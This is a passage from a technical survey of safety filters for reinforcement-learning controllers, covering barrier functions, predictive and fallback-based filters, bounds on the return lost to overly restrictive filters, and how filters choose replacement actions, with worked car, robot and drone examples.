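$$\lambda = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{g(s)^\top a + c(s) - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right), \qquad \phi(s,a) = a - \lambda\, g(s).$$

For example, suppose the quantity is 0.8, the limit is 0.9 and $g = 0.2$. A proposed action of 1 would raise the quantity to 1.0, so $\lambda = 0.1/0.04 = 2.5$. The executed action is then $1 - 2.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5$, which raises the quantity to exactly 0.9.

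The formula assumes that some action satisfies the limits. Dalal and colleagues acknowledge that keeping every state within its limits throughout learning might be intractable in general, because some actions have long-term effects. They argue that in many physical systems a correction over one or a few steps is enough, provided the limits leave some slack.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them the agent moved a ball towards a target by setting its velocity, and in the other two it steered a spaceship by controlling its thrust. They trained $g$ beforehand on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. With the safety layer, the agent violated no constraint in any of the four tasks over ten random seeds. Penalising the agent for approaching the walls did not eliminate violations at any of the six penalty distances they tried. Only the agent with the safety layer learned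 the spaceship tasks.

Much of this success depends on the slack. The ball's region ran from 0 to 1 along each axis, but the layer began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. For the spaceship, the slack was 0.05 at each wall of a corridor 1 unit wide. The slack is necessary because the linear model predicts no change when the action is zero. This is roughly right for a ball whose velocity is the action, but a spaceship keeps drifting after its engines stop. The slack did little harm to performance in the ball tasks, where the target appeared only between 0.2 and 0.8.

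Dalal and colleagues also found that a more accurate $g$ did not always make the layer safer. When they collected the data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the predictions improved but the safety layer performed worse.

A fixed margin wide enough to make a next-step filter safe can be far too restrictive at low speeds. For the car, the margin would have to cover the braking distance from its highest speed, which is 6 metres for a top speed of 6 metres per second and 20 metres for a top speed of 10. The 20-metre margin would also keep a car moving at 2 metres per second 20 metres from the wall, although it could safely roll right up to it.

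### Filters that look further ahead

Checking only the next state is enough if the filter checks whether that state lies in $\Omega^*$, as a least-restrictive filter does, because $\Omega^*$ already accounts for everything that could happen later. The problem is obtaining that information. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) distinguishes filters that compute a safe set explicitly, filters that describe it with a barrier function, and filters that establish safety by finding a plan that avoids failure.

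**Invariant sets and barrier functions.** The car's safe set has a one-line formula. For larger systems, engineers compute the safe set by dynamic programming where they can and otherwise use a smaller controlled-invariant set. Any controlled-invariant set outside $F$ can replace $\Omega^*$ without making the filter unsafe, but a smaller one blocks more actions.

A control barrier function is a function $h$ of the state that is non-negative exactly on such a set. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, give the usual condition for systems that move in discrete steps. With $\kappa$ for the decay rate, to keep it apart from the discount factor, the filter permits an action only if the next state $s'$ satisfies

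$$h(s') \ge (1-\kappa)\, h(s), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1.$$

If every state in the set has such an action, the system never leaves the set. For the car, $h(d,v) = d - B(v)$ works, because full braking reduces $d$ and $B(v)$ by the same amount and leaves $h$ unchanged.

**Predictive filters.** These filters search for a safe plan each time the agent proposes an action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, solve the following problem at every step, starting from the current state $x_0 = s$:

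$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|a - u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1} = f(x_i,u_i), \quad x_i \notin F, \quad x_N \in S_T.$$

Here $f$ is a model of the system, $N$ is the planning horizon, and the terminal set $S_T$ contains states from which a known controller can avoid failure forever. The actions must also stay within the actuators' limits. The filter executes $u_0$ and plans again at the next step. If a safe plan can begin with the proposed action $a$, then $u_0 = a$.

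For the car, the terminal set can be all states in which it has stopped without hitting the wall. With a horizon of three steps, the car at $(10, 4)$ has one step for the proposed action and two for braking, so its speed after the first step can be at most 4. The filter therefore permits only accelerations up to 0. With a horizon of four steps, it permits accelerations up to $4/3$, the true limit.

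The terminal set is necessary because a plan that avoids failure for $N$ steps can still end in a state from which failure is unavoidable. Without a terminal set, a three-step check gives the right limit at $(10, 4)$, but it would accept the state $(18, 10)$. Under full braking from there, the car covers 8, 6 and 4 metres in the first three seconds and reaches the wall at a speed of 4. With a terminal set, a horizon that is too short makes the filter reject safe actions instead of accepting unsafe ones.

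*A Decade of Learning-Based Control* notes that a plan is guaranteed to exist at every later step if the terminal set is controlled-invariant, because the filter can drop the first action of its old plan and add one at the end that keeps the system in the set. Wabersich and Zeilinger's weaker assumption lets the system leave the terminal set as long as it remains safe, so the planning problem can become infeasible. When it does, their filter replans over the remaining steps of the last complete plan and, once those run out, hands control to the terminal controller. This keeps the system safe, but the filter's output depends on how many steps ago it last found a complete plan, so the learner's state has to include that number.

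An inaccurate model can also make the filter's planning problem infeasible. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second planning problem with relaxed constraints that always has a solution. That solution steers the system back to states from which the original filter can plan. This helps if recovery is still possible, but no plan can save the car at $(0, 4)$.

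**Simulated fallback manoeuvres.** A method that takes less computation is to fix one fallback controller in advance and simulate it. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* describes this as a simulation-based variant of the predictive filter. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019), a state is recoverable if the fallback controller safely brings the system into a known invariant set within $N$ steps. The filter executes the learned action if the next state is recoverable and otherwise uses the fallback. *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to systems with random disturbances and gives the example of a robot that can safely brake to a stop. If the car's fallback is full braking and the horizon is long enough, the recoverable states are exactly the states in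 $\Omega^*$.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) applies the idea to systems whose dynamics the filter has to learn. One of its figures shows two trajectories of a cart balancing a pole, both starting within the permitted range of positions and angles. The fallback controller brings one back into the invariant set, while the other leaves the permitted range. A filter that checked only whether the starting states were within that range would treat both the same.

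A fallback filter evaluates a proposed action by what would happen if the fallback took over immediately afterwards. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as a common source of excess caution. For example, a car at a level crossing might have braking as its fallback. If it drove on for one second and then braked, it would stop on the rails, so the filter blocks it from proceeding, even though driving on for three seconds would take it safely across.

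A method called gatekeeper avoids this by simulating several possible times for switching to the fallback. Kim and colleagues prove that it lets the controller act in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. Gatekeeper simulates the agent's policy for several steps, so its decision depends on that policy as well as on the proposed action. This complicates reinforcement learning because the filter changes as the policy changes during training.

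### Telling the two errors apart in practice

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on the same simulated robot car, both with a fallback controller trained by reinforcement learning. One filter used a neural network to estimate whether a state was safe. The other simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback, and permitted the action only if the car reached a safe state such as a standstill. Over two tasks and five random seeds, the simulation-based filter allowed no violations in training. The neural network filter allowed some, but fewer than either of two learning methods without a filter.

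The agents behind both filters earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered agents. When the task was to drive quickly around a circle inside a walled area, the agent behind the simulation-based filter earned significantly more than the agent behind the neural-network filter. The simulation-based filter may still have blocked safe actions, because simulation can certify only states from which the learned fallback succeeds. The experiments do not show how many safe actions it blocked, because the robot car's true safe set is unknown.

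A learned filter can also make both errors, each in different states. The errors then raise the return in some states and lower it in others, so a return close to the constrained optimum would not prove that the filter is accurate.

An engineer with a simulator can look for each error separately. To check whether the filter permits too much, the engineer can search the states reachable through permitted actions for one where the filter permits no action, such as $(0, 4)$ for the next-step filter. To check whether it permits too little, the engineer can take a blocked action in the simulator and then run the strongest available fallback. If the system reaches a known safe state and the simulator is accurate, the filter blocked a safe action. If the fallback fails, the action may still be safe, because a better controller might have succeeded.

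### How much return a restrictive filter can cost

Suppose a filter returns only safe actions but not all of them. In each state $s$ of $\Omega^*$ it permits a non-empty set $\hat{A}(s)$ inside $A_{\text{safe}}(s)$. Let $Q^*_{\text{safe}}(s,u)$ be the return from executing $u$ once and then following the best safe policy, with every safe action available again. The gap

$$\Delta(s) = V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - \max_{u \in \hat{A}(s)} Q^*_{\text{safe}}(s,u)$$

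is the loss from using the best permitted action for a single step. If $\delta$ is the largest gap in any state, then

$$V^*_{\text{safe}}(s) - V^*_\phi(s) \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma} \quad \text{for every } s \in \Omega^*.$$

To prove this, let $\hat{\pi}$ be the policy that always chooses the permitted action with the highest $Q^*_{\text{safe}}$. (If no action attains the maximum, an action arbitrarily close to it will do.) Let $D$ be the largest difference between $V^*_{\text{safe}}$ and $V^{\hat{\pi}}$ in any state. Compared with the best safe policy, $\hat{\pi}$ loses at most $\delta$ in the first step. From the next state onwards it loses at most $D$, which the discount factor reduces to $\gamma D$. Hence

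$$D \le \delta + \gamma D, \quad\text{so}\quad D \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

The filter permits everything that $\hat{\pi}$ does, so the filtered optimum is at least as high as $V^{\hat{\pi}}$, and the bound follows.

The bound is exact in the earlier one-state example, where the filter replaces both $b$ and $c$ with $a$. The constrained optimum is 20, and choosing $a$ once and then acting optimally gives $1 + 0.9 \times 20 = 19$, so $\delta = 1$. The bound is $1/(1-0.9) = 10$, which equals the difference between 20 and the filtered optimum of 10. The bound is reached because the filter blocks the better action at every step, so the learner loses 1 each time.

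The bound is much less accurate when the filter matters only once. Suppose an agent at a junction chooses between a route of 4 steps and a route of 8 steps to a goal, with a reward of 1 on the last step. Both routes are safe, but the filter blocks the shorter one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the returns are

$$0.9^3 = 0.729 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^7 = 0.478.$$

The filter therefore lowers the agent's return by 0.251, about a third of what is achievable. The gap is also 0.251 at the junction and zero everywhere else, so $\delta = 0.251$. The bound is then 2.51, which is ten times the actual loss and more than the reward of 1 that any policy could earn.

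The bound is too high because it assumes that the agent meets the largest gap at every step. The exact loss of $\hat{\pi}$ is the discounted sum of the gaps it actually meets:

$$V^*_{\text{safe}}(s_0) - V^{\hat{\pi}}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Delta(s_t)\Big].$$

This is a case of the performance difference lemma, which Wagener and colleagues also use. For the agent at the junction, only the first term is non-zero, and the sum is 0.251. The simple bound is therefore a reasonable guide for restrictions that always apply, such as a speed limit set too low, but a poor one for restrictions that rarely apply. Both formulas require $V^*_{\text{safe}}$, which engineers can compute only for small models.

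### Why filters block safe actions

In the car example, the size of the error is easy to calculate for several common designs. Here is the largest acceleration each filter permits at $(10, 4)$:

| Filter | Largest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|
| Next-step check | 2 (unsafe) |
| Exact safe set | 4/3 |
| Simulated fallback, braking fully | 4/3 |
| Safe set with the wall assumed to be 2 metres closer | 2/3 |
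| Barrier function with decay rate $\kappa = 0.5$ | 0 |
| Simulated fallback, braking at half strength | 0 |
| Predictive filter with three steps, ending at a standstill | 0 |
| Barrier function with decay rate $\kappa = 0.25$ | −1 |

At $(10, 4)$ the barrier function $h = d - B(v)$ equals 8. With a decay rate of $\kappa = 1$, the condition requires $h$ to stay non-negative, which gives the exact limit of $4/3$. With $\kappa = 0.5$, $h$ must be at least 4 after the next step, which rules out any acceleration. With $\kappa = 0.25$, $h$ must be at least 6, so the car has to brake even though the wall is 10 metres away and the car could stop within 2 metres.

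Engineers choose lower decay rates so that the system slows down smoothly as it approaches the boundary. If the car earns 1 per metre as before, a decay rate of 0.5 lowers the best return starting at $(10, 4)$ by about 5%, from 9.41 to 8.98.

Safety margins compensate for errors in the model or the sensors. The monitor that Hunt and colleagues used includes a margin for error in the detected positions of obstacles. Wabersich and Zeilinger tighten the constraints along the planned trajectory so that the true state stays within the original constraints with a chosen probability. The less certain the model is, the more this tightening shrinks the allowed region.

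Gros and colleagues note that the set of safe actions can have a complicated, non-convex shape and can be too difficult to compute exactly, so engineers may need to use a convex set that fits inside it. A convex set contains every point on the line segment between any two of its members.

Suppose a car can avoid an obstacle by steering sharply left or right, but not by going straight. A convex set that contains both safe options also contains going straight, so a safe convex approximation must exclude one side. If it keeps the side with the 8-step route to the goal and excludes the side with the 4-step route, the learner loses 0.251, the same loss as at the junction.

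**Weak fallback controllers.** If the car's fallback brakes by only 1 per second, it needs $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$ metres to stop from a speed of 4. At $(10, 4)$ the filter does not let the car speed up, because keeping its current speed will leave it exactly 6 metres after the next step. The car could brake harder, but the filter does not account for this.

When the filter intervenes, *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the fallback action with a better one from a planner that also considers the reward. But the method still uses the original fallback to decide which states are recoverable, so the filter blocks the same proposals as before.

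Kim and colleagues describe how simulating the fallback for longer enlarges the certified set. The fallback has to bring the system into a terminal set that the system then never leaves. With a horizon of zero, the certified set is only that terminal set. It grows with the horizon up to a certain length, beyond which only a better fallback can enlarge it. Kim and colleagues compared three such filters with the true safe set for a mass moving in a plane, a system with four state dimensions for which the exact set can still be computed.

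### The bound of Wagener, Boots and Cheng

Wagener and colleagues derived a different bound, for agents that train with a filter but run without it. Their filter compares risks. Let $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ be an estimate of the discounted probability of failure after action $a$ if a fallback policy $\mu$ takes over, and $\bar{Q}(s,\mu)$ the corresponding estimate if $\mu$ acts from the start. The filter blocks $a$ if

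$$\bar{Q}(s,a) - \bar{Q}(s,\mu) > \eta$$

for a chosen threshold $\eta$. Because the comparison is with the fallback, the filter does not block everything in states where the fallback itself is likely to fail.

In the training process, a blocked action ends the episode with a reward of −1. All other rewards lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a learning algorithm finds a policy $\hat{\pi}$ within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum of this process. Then, in the original process without the filter, it satisfies

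$$V^{\hat{\pi}}(d_0) \ge V^{\pi^*}(d_0) - \frac{2\,P_{\mathcal{G}}(\pi^*)}{1-\gamma} - \varepsilon$$

for any policy $\pi^*$ used for comparison, where $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states. $P_{\mathcal{G}}(\pi^*)$ is the probability that $\pi^*$ would propose a blocked action, averaged over horizons of different lengths:

$$P_{\mathcal{G}}(\pi^*) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{h=0}^{\infty} \gamma^h \Pr[\pi^* \text{ proposes a blocked action within its first } h \text{ steps}].$$

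The proof compares each policy's return in the training process with its return in the original process. The training process never gives a higher return, because it can only cut rewards short and add a penalty. For $\pi^*$, the return falls by at most $1 + 1/(1-\gamma)$ times $P_{\mathcal{G}}(\pi^*)$, where the 1 is for the penalty and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the most that the missed rewards can total. Since $\hat{\pi}$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the training process, its return there is at least that of $\pi^*$ minus $\varepsilon$. The result follows because $1 + 1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$.

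A second inequality limits the risk. Without the filter, the discounted failure probability of $\hat{\pi}$ exceeds the estimate for the fallback policy by at most

$$\frac{\min\{\sigma + \eta,\ 2\gamma\}}{1-\gamma} + \varepsilon,$$

where $\sigma$ allows for risk estimates that are too optimistic. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\sigma = 0$ and a threshold of $\eta = 0.01$, the first term is already 1, so the guarantee is useful only for thresholds well below $1 - \gamma$.

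Unlike $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, the first bound depends on how often the filter would block a good policy, not on how good the remaining actions are. At the junction, the filter blocks the best policy's first action, so $P_{\mathcal{G}}(\pi^*) = 0.9$ and the bound is 18, while the actual loss is 0.251. If the permitted route took 5 steps instead of 8, the loss would fall to 0.073, but the bound would still be 18. Returns in this setting cannot exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is informative only when $P_{\mathcal{G}}(\pi^*)$ is below one half.

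Wagener and colleagues also show how to keep that probability low. Among filters of this type that have a threshold of zero and the lowest possible estimated risk, the one whose fallback minimises the true probability of failure gives the agent the most room to act before the filter intervenes.

In one study, a simulated point robot followed a circular path inside a restricted region, and the filter's fallback was to decelerate. The filtered agents achieved higher return than three constrained learning methods and were safer both during and after training. On the half-cheetah, the filtered agents had orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the same three methods, and their return after training was about the same as that of constrained policy optimization, one of the three.

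## Choosing the action that replaces an unsafe one

When an agent proposes an unsafe action, several safe actions may be available to replace it, and most filters choose the one nearest to the proposed action. But the distance between two actions is a poor predictor of the difference in their returns, so the nearest safe action can be much worse than the best one. How much this matters depends mainly on whether the agent learned with the filter in place.

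### The nearest safe action and the best one

Take a single state in which an action consists of two numbers, $u_1$ and $u_2$, and suppose that the total future cost of an action is

$$C(u) = (u_1-2)^2 + 9(u_2-1)^2.$$

Lower values of $C$ are better, so $C$ is an action-value function with its sign reversed. The filter permits only actions with $u_1 + u_2 \le 1$.

Without the filter, the best action is $(2, 1)$, with cost 0. Its two numbers add up to 3, which is 2 above the limit, so projection subtracts 1 from each and returns $(1, 0)$. That action has cost $1 + 9 = 10$.

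To find the best permitted action, substitute $u_1 = 1 - u_2$ into the cost, which gives $(1+u_2)^2 + 9(u_2-1)^2$. Its derivative is zero when

$$2(1+u_2) + 18(u_2-1) = 0, \quad\text{so}\quad u_2 = 0.8.$$

The best permitted action is therefore $(0.2, 0.8)$, with a cost of $3.24 + 0.36 = 3.6$. Projection changes $u_1$ and $u_2$ by the same amount, although an error in $u_2$ adds nine times as much to the cost as an equal error in $u_1$.

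The difference of 6.4 is the loss from using the nearest action once. If the system stayed in this state and the filter projected the same proposal at every step, the losses would add up to $6.4/(1-0.9) = 64$ for $\gamma = 0.9$.

The nearest safe action is also the best one in some cases, such as when cost depends only on the distance from the proposal. The two also match when the action is a single number, the safe actions form an interval, and the return falls steadily on both sides of the proposal. The best safe action is then the end of the interval closest to the proposal, which is why projection often works well for a car that only chooses its acceleration.

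Gros and colleagues use this distinction to criticise a common way of making Q-learning safe, which is to find the action with the highest estimated value and then project it onto the safe set. They recommend choosing the safe action with the highest estimated value instead. If the estimates are exact for every safe action in every state, this gives the best safe policy, because a better one would have to choose a safe action with a higher value in some state, and no such action exists.

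Their argument doesn't require correct estimates for unsafe actions. An agent behind a filter never corrects its estimates for actions it cannot execute, such as action $c$ in the one-state example. Projecting the action with the highest estimate can therefore give a poor replacement even when the estimates for all safe actions are exact.

The restriction to safe actions has to apply during learning as well as when the agent finally chooses. Suppose an agent can safely turn left or right at a junction, then takes one more action before the episode ends. On the left, an unsafe action earns 10 and a safe one earns 1. On the right, a safe action earns 2. If the agent learns as though the unsafe action were available, it will turn left and then, restricted to safe actions, earn 1 instead of 2.

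With $\gamma = 0.9$, ordinary Q-learning values the left turn at 9 and the right turn at 1.8. The agent turns left, the filter then blocks the unsafe action, and the return is 0.9. If the learning update considers only safe actions at the next step, the left turn is worth 0.9 and the agent correctly turns right.

Gros and colleagues therefore also restrict the optimisation in the Q-learning update to the safe set. SARSA, a variant that updates towards the value of the action the agent actually takes next, doesn't need this change as long as the agent always chooses from that set.

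### What changes when the agent trains behind the filter

An agent that trains behind the filter can learn to propose the best safe action, so the choice of replacement does not change the optimum under a least-restrictive filter. In the example, the agent can propose $(0.2, 0.8)$ directly, or it can propose $(1.2, 1.8)$ or any other action that projection turns into $(0.2, 0.8)$.

The replacement can still affect how the agent gets there. Suppose the agent first proposes $(2, 1)$ and then adjusts its proposal in whichever direction lowers the cost after filtering. Changing both numbers by the same amount doesn't affect this cost, because projection cancels the change. Lowering $u_1$ while raising $u_2$ reduces the cost, so the proposal moves to $(1.2, 1.8)$ and the cost falls from 10 to 3.6.

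Now suppose the filter replaces every unsafe proposal with $(0, 0)$, which costs 13. Small changes to an unsafe proposal no longer change the cost, so the agent can't tell from them which way to improve. The lowest attainable cost is still 3.6, but the agent first has to find a safe proposal by exploring.

A better replacement therefore raises the return directly when the policy is fixed, for example because it was trained without the filter or because a person is operating the machine. If the policy is still in training and the filter permits the same actions, a better replacement can help only by making learning easier.

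### Robots that stop in front of an obstacle

A projection filter can stop a robot even when there is a safe way round an obstacle. Suppose a robot moves in a plane and its action is its velocity. A round obstacle with radius 1 is centred at $(0, 0)$, and the goal is at $(3, 0)$. The agent learned without the obstacle and always heads straight for the goal.

When the robot reaches the obstacle at $(-1, 0)$, the agent proposes the velocity $(1, 0)$. The filter permits only velocities that do not point into the obstacle, so the first component can be at most 0. The filter replaces the proposal with the nearest permitted velocity, $(0, 0)$, and the robot stops. Since the agent's proposal depends only on the position, it proposes $(1, 0)$ at every later step, and the robot never moves again.

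An agent that trains behind this filter gets no reward for standing still. It can learn to propose $(1, 1)$, which projection turns into $(0, 1)$, so the robot steps sideways.

The point where the robot stops is called an undesired equilibrium. In this example it is unstable, so a small disturbance is enough to free the robot. If the robot arrives slightly above or below the centre line, the filter leaves it some sideways velocity and it slides round the obstacle.

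Other equilibria are stable, so a robot that starts nearby ends up stuck there. Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada (2020) proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* that this can happen even with a single round obstacle. Their controller chooses the smallest input that satisfies a hard safety constraint and a softer constraint requiring progress towards the goal. It doesn't filter a learned policy, but a projection filter can have the same problem.

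We can show this with the obstacle from their simulations, which has radius 1.5 and centre $(0, 3)$. The goal is the origin. Suppose the agent proposes the velocity $(-6x_1, -x_2)$ at position $(x_1, x_2)$, so it corrects horizontal errors six times as strongly as vertical ones. At the top of the obstacle, $(0, 4.5)$, the proposal points straight down and the filter stops the robot.

Now place the robot on the edge of the obstacle, at an angle $\varphi$ from the top. After projection, its velocity along the edge, away from the top, is

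$$\sin\varphi\,(3 - 7.5\cos\varphi).$$

This velocity is negative for angles below about 66 degrees, so the robot slides back to the top. If the proposal were $(-x_1, -x_2)$, the velocity would be $3\sin\varphi$, which is positive, and the robot would slide off the obstacle and reach the goal. The strong horizontal correction traps the robot, although it causes no trouble without an obstacle.

With the controller that Reis and colleagues studied, even a robot starting at $(4, 4)$, well away from the obstacle, never reached the goal. They propose rotating the function that measures progress whenever the robot gets close to the obstacle, so that the direction of progress never points straight into it. They prove that this removes all equilibria from the obstacle's edge, and in their simulations every trajectory reached the goal. The rotation adds a variable that changes over time, so an agent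 learning behind such a controller would need to observe it.

*Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) summarises several studies of this problem. A filter around a controller that would otherwise always reach its goal can create additional equilibria, endless loops, or trajectories that run off to infinity. With an obstacle, the best possible outcome is usually a single unstable equilibrium, because robots on one side have to pass the obstacle on the left and robots on the other side on the right. If the controller's output varies continuously with position, there must be a point in between where the robot stops.

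Chen and colleagues then train the controller together with the filter. They simulate the filtered system from many starting points. To bring the trajectories closer to the goal, they adjust the controller, the rate at which the robot may approach the boundary, and the weights the filter uses to measure distance between actions. Their method ensures that, throughout training, the controller would be stable even without the filter.

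They tested it on a simulated robot in a plane whose action was its velocity:

| Environment | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inside a round permitted region | One stable and one unstable equilibrium | None observed |
| One round obstacle | One stable equilibrium | One unstable equilibrium |
| Five elliptical obstacles and outer walls | Three stable and one unstable equilibrium | Only unstable equilibria |

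After training, all the simulated trajectories reached the goal. These results support training a controller with its filter in place, but they cover only linear controllers for a very simple robot. The method also doesn't rule out remaining stable equilibria, since it checks for them only by simulating trajectories.

### Measuring distance by its effect on return

Another remedy keeps the policy fixed and changes how the filter measures distance. Lin and Xu (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters*, make changes expensive in directions where they would reduce the return most. Their filter returns

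$$\phi(s,a) = \arg\min_{u \text{ permitted in } s} (u-a)^\top W(s)\,(u-a), \qquad W(s) = -\nabla_u^2 Q(s,a).$$

The matrix $W(s)$ contains the negated second derivatives of the action-value function at the proposed action. These measure how sharply the return falls as the executed action moves away from the proposal.

In the quadratic example, $W$ has diagonal entries 2 and 18, so the filter minimises $2(u_1-2)^2 + 18(u_2-1)^2$. This is twice the original cost, so the filter returns $(0.2, 0.8)$, the best permitted action. Lin and Xu prove that filtering with $W$ always returns the best permitted action when $Q$ is quadratic in the action and the agent proposes the action that maximises it.

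For other functions, the value of the filter's choice is within

$$\frac{L D^3}{3\mu^3}$$

of the best permitted value. Here $L$ limits how fast the second derivatives change from one action to another, $\mu^2$ is the smallest curvature of $Q$, and $D$ is the greatest weighted distance from the proposal among the actions under comparison. The bound follows from a Taylor expansion: the filter handles the quadratic part exactly, so only the remaining terms can cause a loss.

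In the example, $D^2 = 20$ and $\mu^2 = 2$, so the bound is about $10.5L$. If the cost is exactly quadratic, the weighted choice beats the nearest action by 6.4. If the cost also has higher-order terms, the weighted choice is guaranteed to be at least as good as long as $10.5L \le 6.4$, which means $L$ is at most about 0.6. For larger $L$, the nearest action could be better.

This approach is faster than optimising $Q$ directly. When the permitted set is convex, finding the nearest action in the weighted sense is a convex problem, whereas a learned $Q$ can have many local optima. Lin and Xu found that a simulated quadrotor following a path past obstacles stayed closer to the path with the weighted filter than with ordinary projection, and that the two methods took about as long to compute.

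Their theory covers a single decision, so what it implies about long-term reward depends on how $Q$ was learned. Their update takes the maximum over all actions in the next state, including unsafe ones. As in the junction example, such a $Q$ overestimates states that are valuable only because of an unsafe action, so the weighted filter finds nearly the best action according to the wrong values.

If the error in the learned curvature $W$ is at most $\rho$, the bound also grows by a term proportional to $\sqrt{\rho}$, so reducing this term tenfold requires reducing $\rho$ a hundredfold. None of these errors affects which actions the filter permits. However, Lin and Xu's filter checks only the next state, and the version in their simulation allows small violations of the constraint, so its safety still depends on the permitted set.

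### Corrections that add up over time

Choosing the nearest action at each step can also lead to large corrections later. Suppose the car approaching the wall is at $(10, 4)$ and the agent always proposes to keep the current speed. Under projection, the car drives to $(6, 4)$ and then $(2, 4)$ with no correction. At $(2, 4)$ only full braking is safe, so the filter brakes by 2 twice and the car stops at the wall. The squared corrections sum to $4 + 4 = 8$.

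If the filter had instead braked by $2/3$ for six seconds, the car would also have stopped exactly at the wall. The squared corrections would have added up to only $6 \times 4/9 = 2.67$.

Autenrieb and colleagues built a filter that takes such later corrections into account. They start from a fixed controller $k(x)$, which maps each state $x$ to a proposed action, and train a neural network $W(x)$ to estimate the smallest total of squared corrections that this controller will need from state $x$ onwards. For a possible action $u$ leading to state $x'$, they compute

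$$e(x,u) = \|u - k(x)\|^2 + W(x') - W(x).$$

The quantity $e$ is the current correction plus the change in expected future corrections. If the estimate $W$ is exact, $e$ is zero for the best action and at least zero for every other permitted action. The filter searches for a permitted action close to the proposal and penalizes actions whose $e$ exceeds a chosen tolerance $\eta$. If the proposal is safe and within the tolerance, the filter leaves it unchanged.

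The barrier condition remains a hard constraint, so the system stays safe even if the neural network is wrong. The effect on performance can be checked after a run. Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which $e$ exceeded the tolerance at step $t$. Adding up the values of $e$ over $N$ steps cancels all the intermediate values of $W$, which gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\|u_t - k(x_t)\|^2 \le W(x_0) - W(x_N) + N\eta + \sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\delta_t.$$

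The bound doesn't require knowing the true minimum. But the filter may often exceed the tolerance, so the bound doesn't guarantee in advance that the filter will improve on ordinary projection.

Autenrieb and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated quadrotor that had to fly past two spherical obstacles. They compared four filters from 100 starting points that they had not used in training:

| Filter | Mean total of squared corrections | Mean computing time per step |
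|---|---|---|
| Ordinary barrier filter | 200.5 | 0.31 ms |
| Projection of an action based on an estimate of task value | 188.8 | 0.50 ms |
| Learned cost of future corrections | 101.3 | 3.31 ms |
| Planning 15 steps ahead | 83.8 | 24.97 ms |

All four filters kept the quadrotor safe and got it to the goal. The learned filter roughly halved the corrections and took about an eighth of the time planning took. Two more networks, trained from different random initialisations, gave similar reductions. However, the obstacles were in the same places during training and testing, so the results do not show how the network would perform in a new environment.

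In one run, the first proposed action was safe, so the ordinary filter executed it. The learned filter changed it, making a correction of 0.72 that lowered expected future corrections by 0.70. Over the whole run, corrections totalled 93.6 with the learned filter, compared with 218.0 with the ordinary one, and the smallest distance to an obstacle was 22 centimetres instead of 6.

Smaller corrections do not always mean a higher return. With the earlier reward of 1 per metre and $\gamma = 0.9$, the path with late braking from $(10, 4)$ gives

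$$4 + 0.9 \times 4 + 0.81 \times 2 = 9.22,$$

while the path with gentle braking gives only 8.76. Gentle braking corrects the agent less but gets the car to the wall later. The filter would be useful if the original controller represents what the operator wants, but not if the controller is simply an intermediate stage of an agent that is still learning.

### Oscillation at the boundary

A related problem is chattering, in which the agent repeatedly pushes the system towards the boundary and the filter pushes it back. The resulting rapid changes in the input can reduce performance, and can also endanger safety because the filter's model may be inaccurate for them.

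Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, traced the problem to the objective of predictive filters, which minimise only the next correction even though they plan many steps ahead. Their filter minimises a weighted sum of the next $M$ corrections:

$$\sum_{j=0}^{M-1} w_j \|\pi(x_j) - u_j\|^2.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $x_j$ and $u_j$ are the planned states and actions, and the weights $w_j$ shrink for later steps. The usual predictive filter is the case $M = 1$. The filter predicts what the agent will propose by simulating the policy with its model of the system. The constraints are unchanged, so under the usual assumptions about the model, if a safe plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step.

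They flew a small drone with a simple linear controller along a path that crossed the permitted boundaries. The table shows averages over five flights with each filter:

| Measure | Next correction only | Next 10 corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the oscillation near the boundary | 16.3 cm | 3.6 cm |
| Total rate of change of the input | 30.26 | 6.18 |
| Largest correction | 0.46 m | 0.30 m |
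| Number of corrected steps, out of 497 | 76 | 194 |

The drone flew much more smoothly with the longer horizon, but the filter intervened about two and a half times as often, making small corrections early instead of large ones at the boundary. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also tested two controllers trained by reinforcement learning in simulations of a cart balancing a pole. In those simulations, a ten-step horizon increased the computing time by about 60%.

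The obvious alternative, a penalty on rapid changes in the input, reduced the rate of change to 15.86, but the filter then corrected 299 steps of the drone's flight. In simulation, the filter with this penalty also altered a fast but safe movement that the multi-step filter left unchanged.

The multi-step filter may change a safe proposal to avoid larger corrections later, so it isn't least-restrictive. An agent that trains behind it may therefore have a lower optimum. Like gatekeeper, the filter changes whenever the agent's policy does.

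### Planning a recovery instead of stopping

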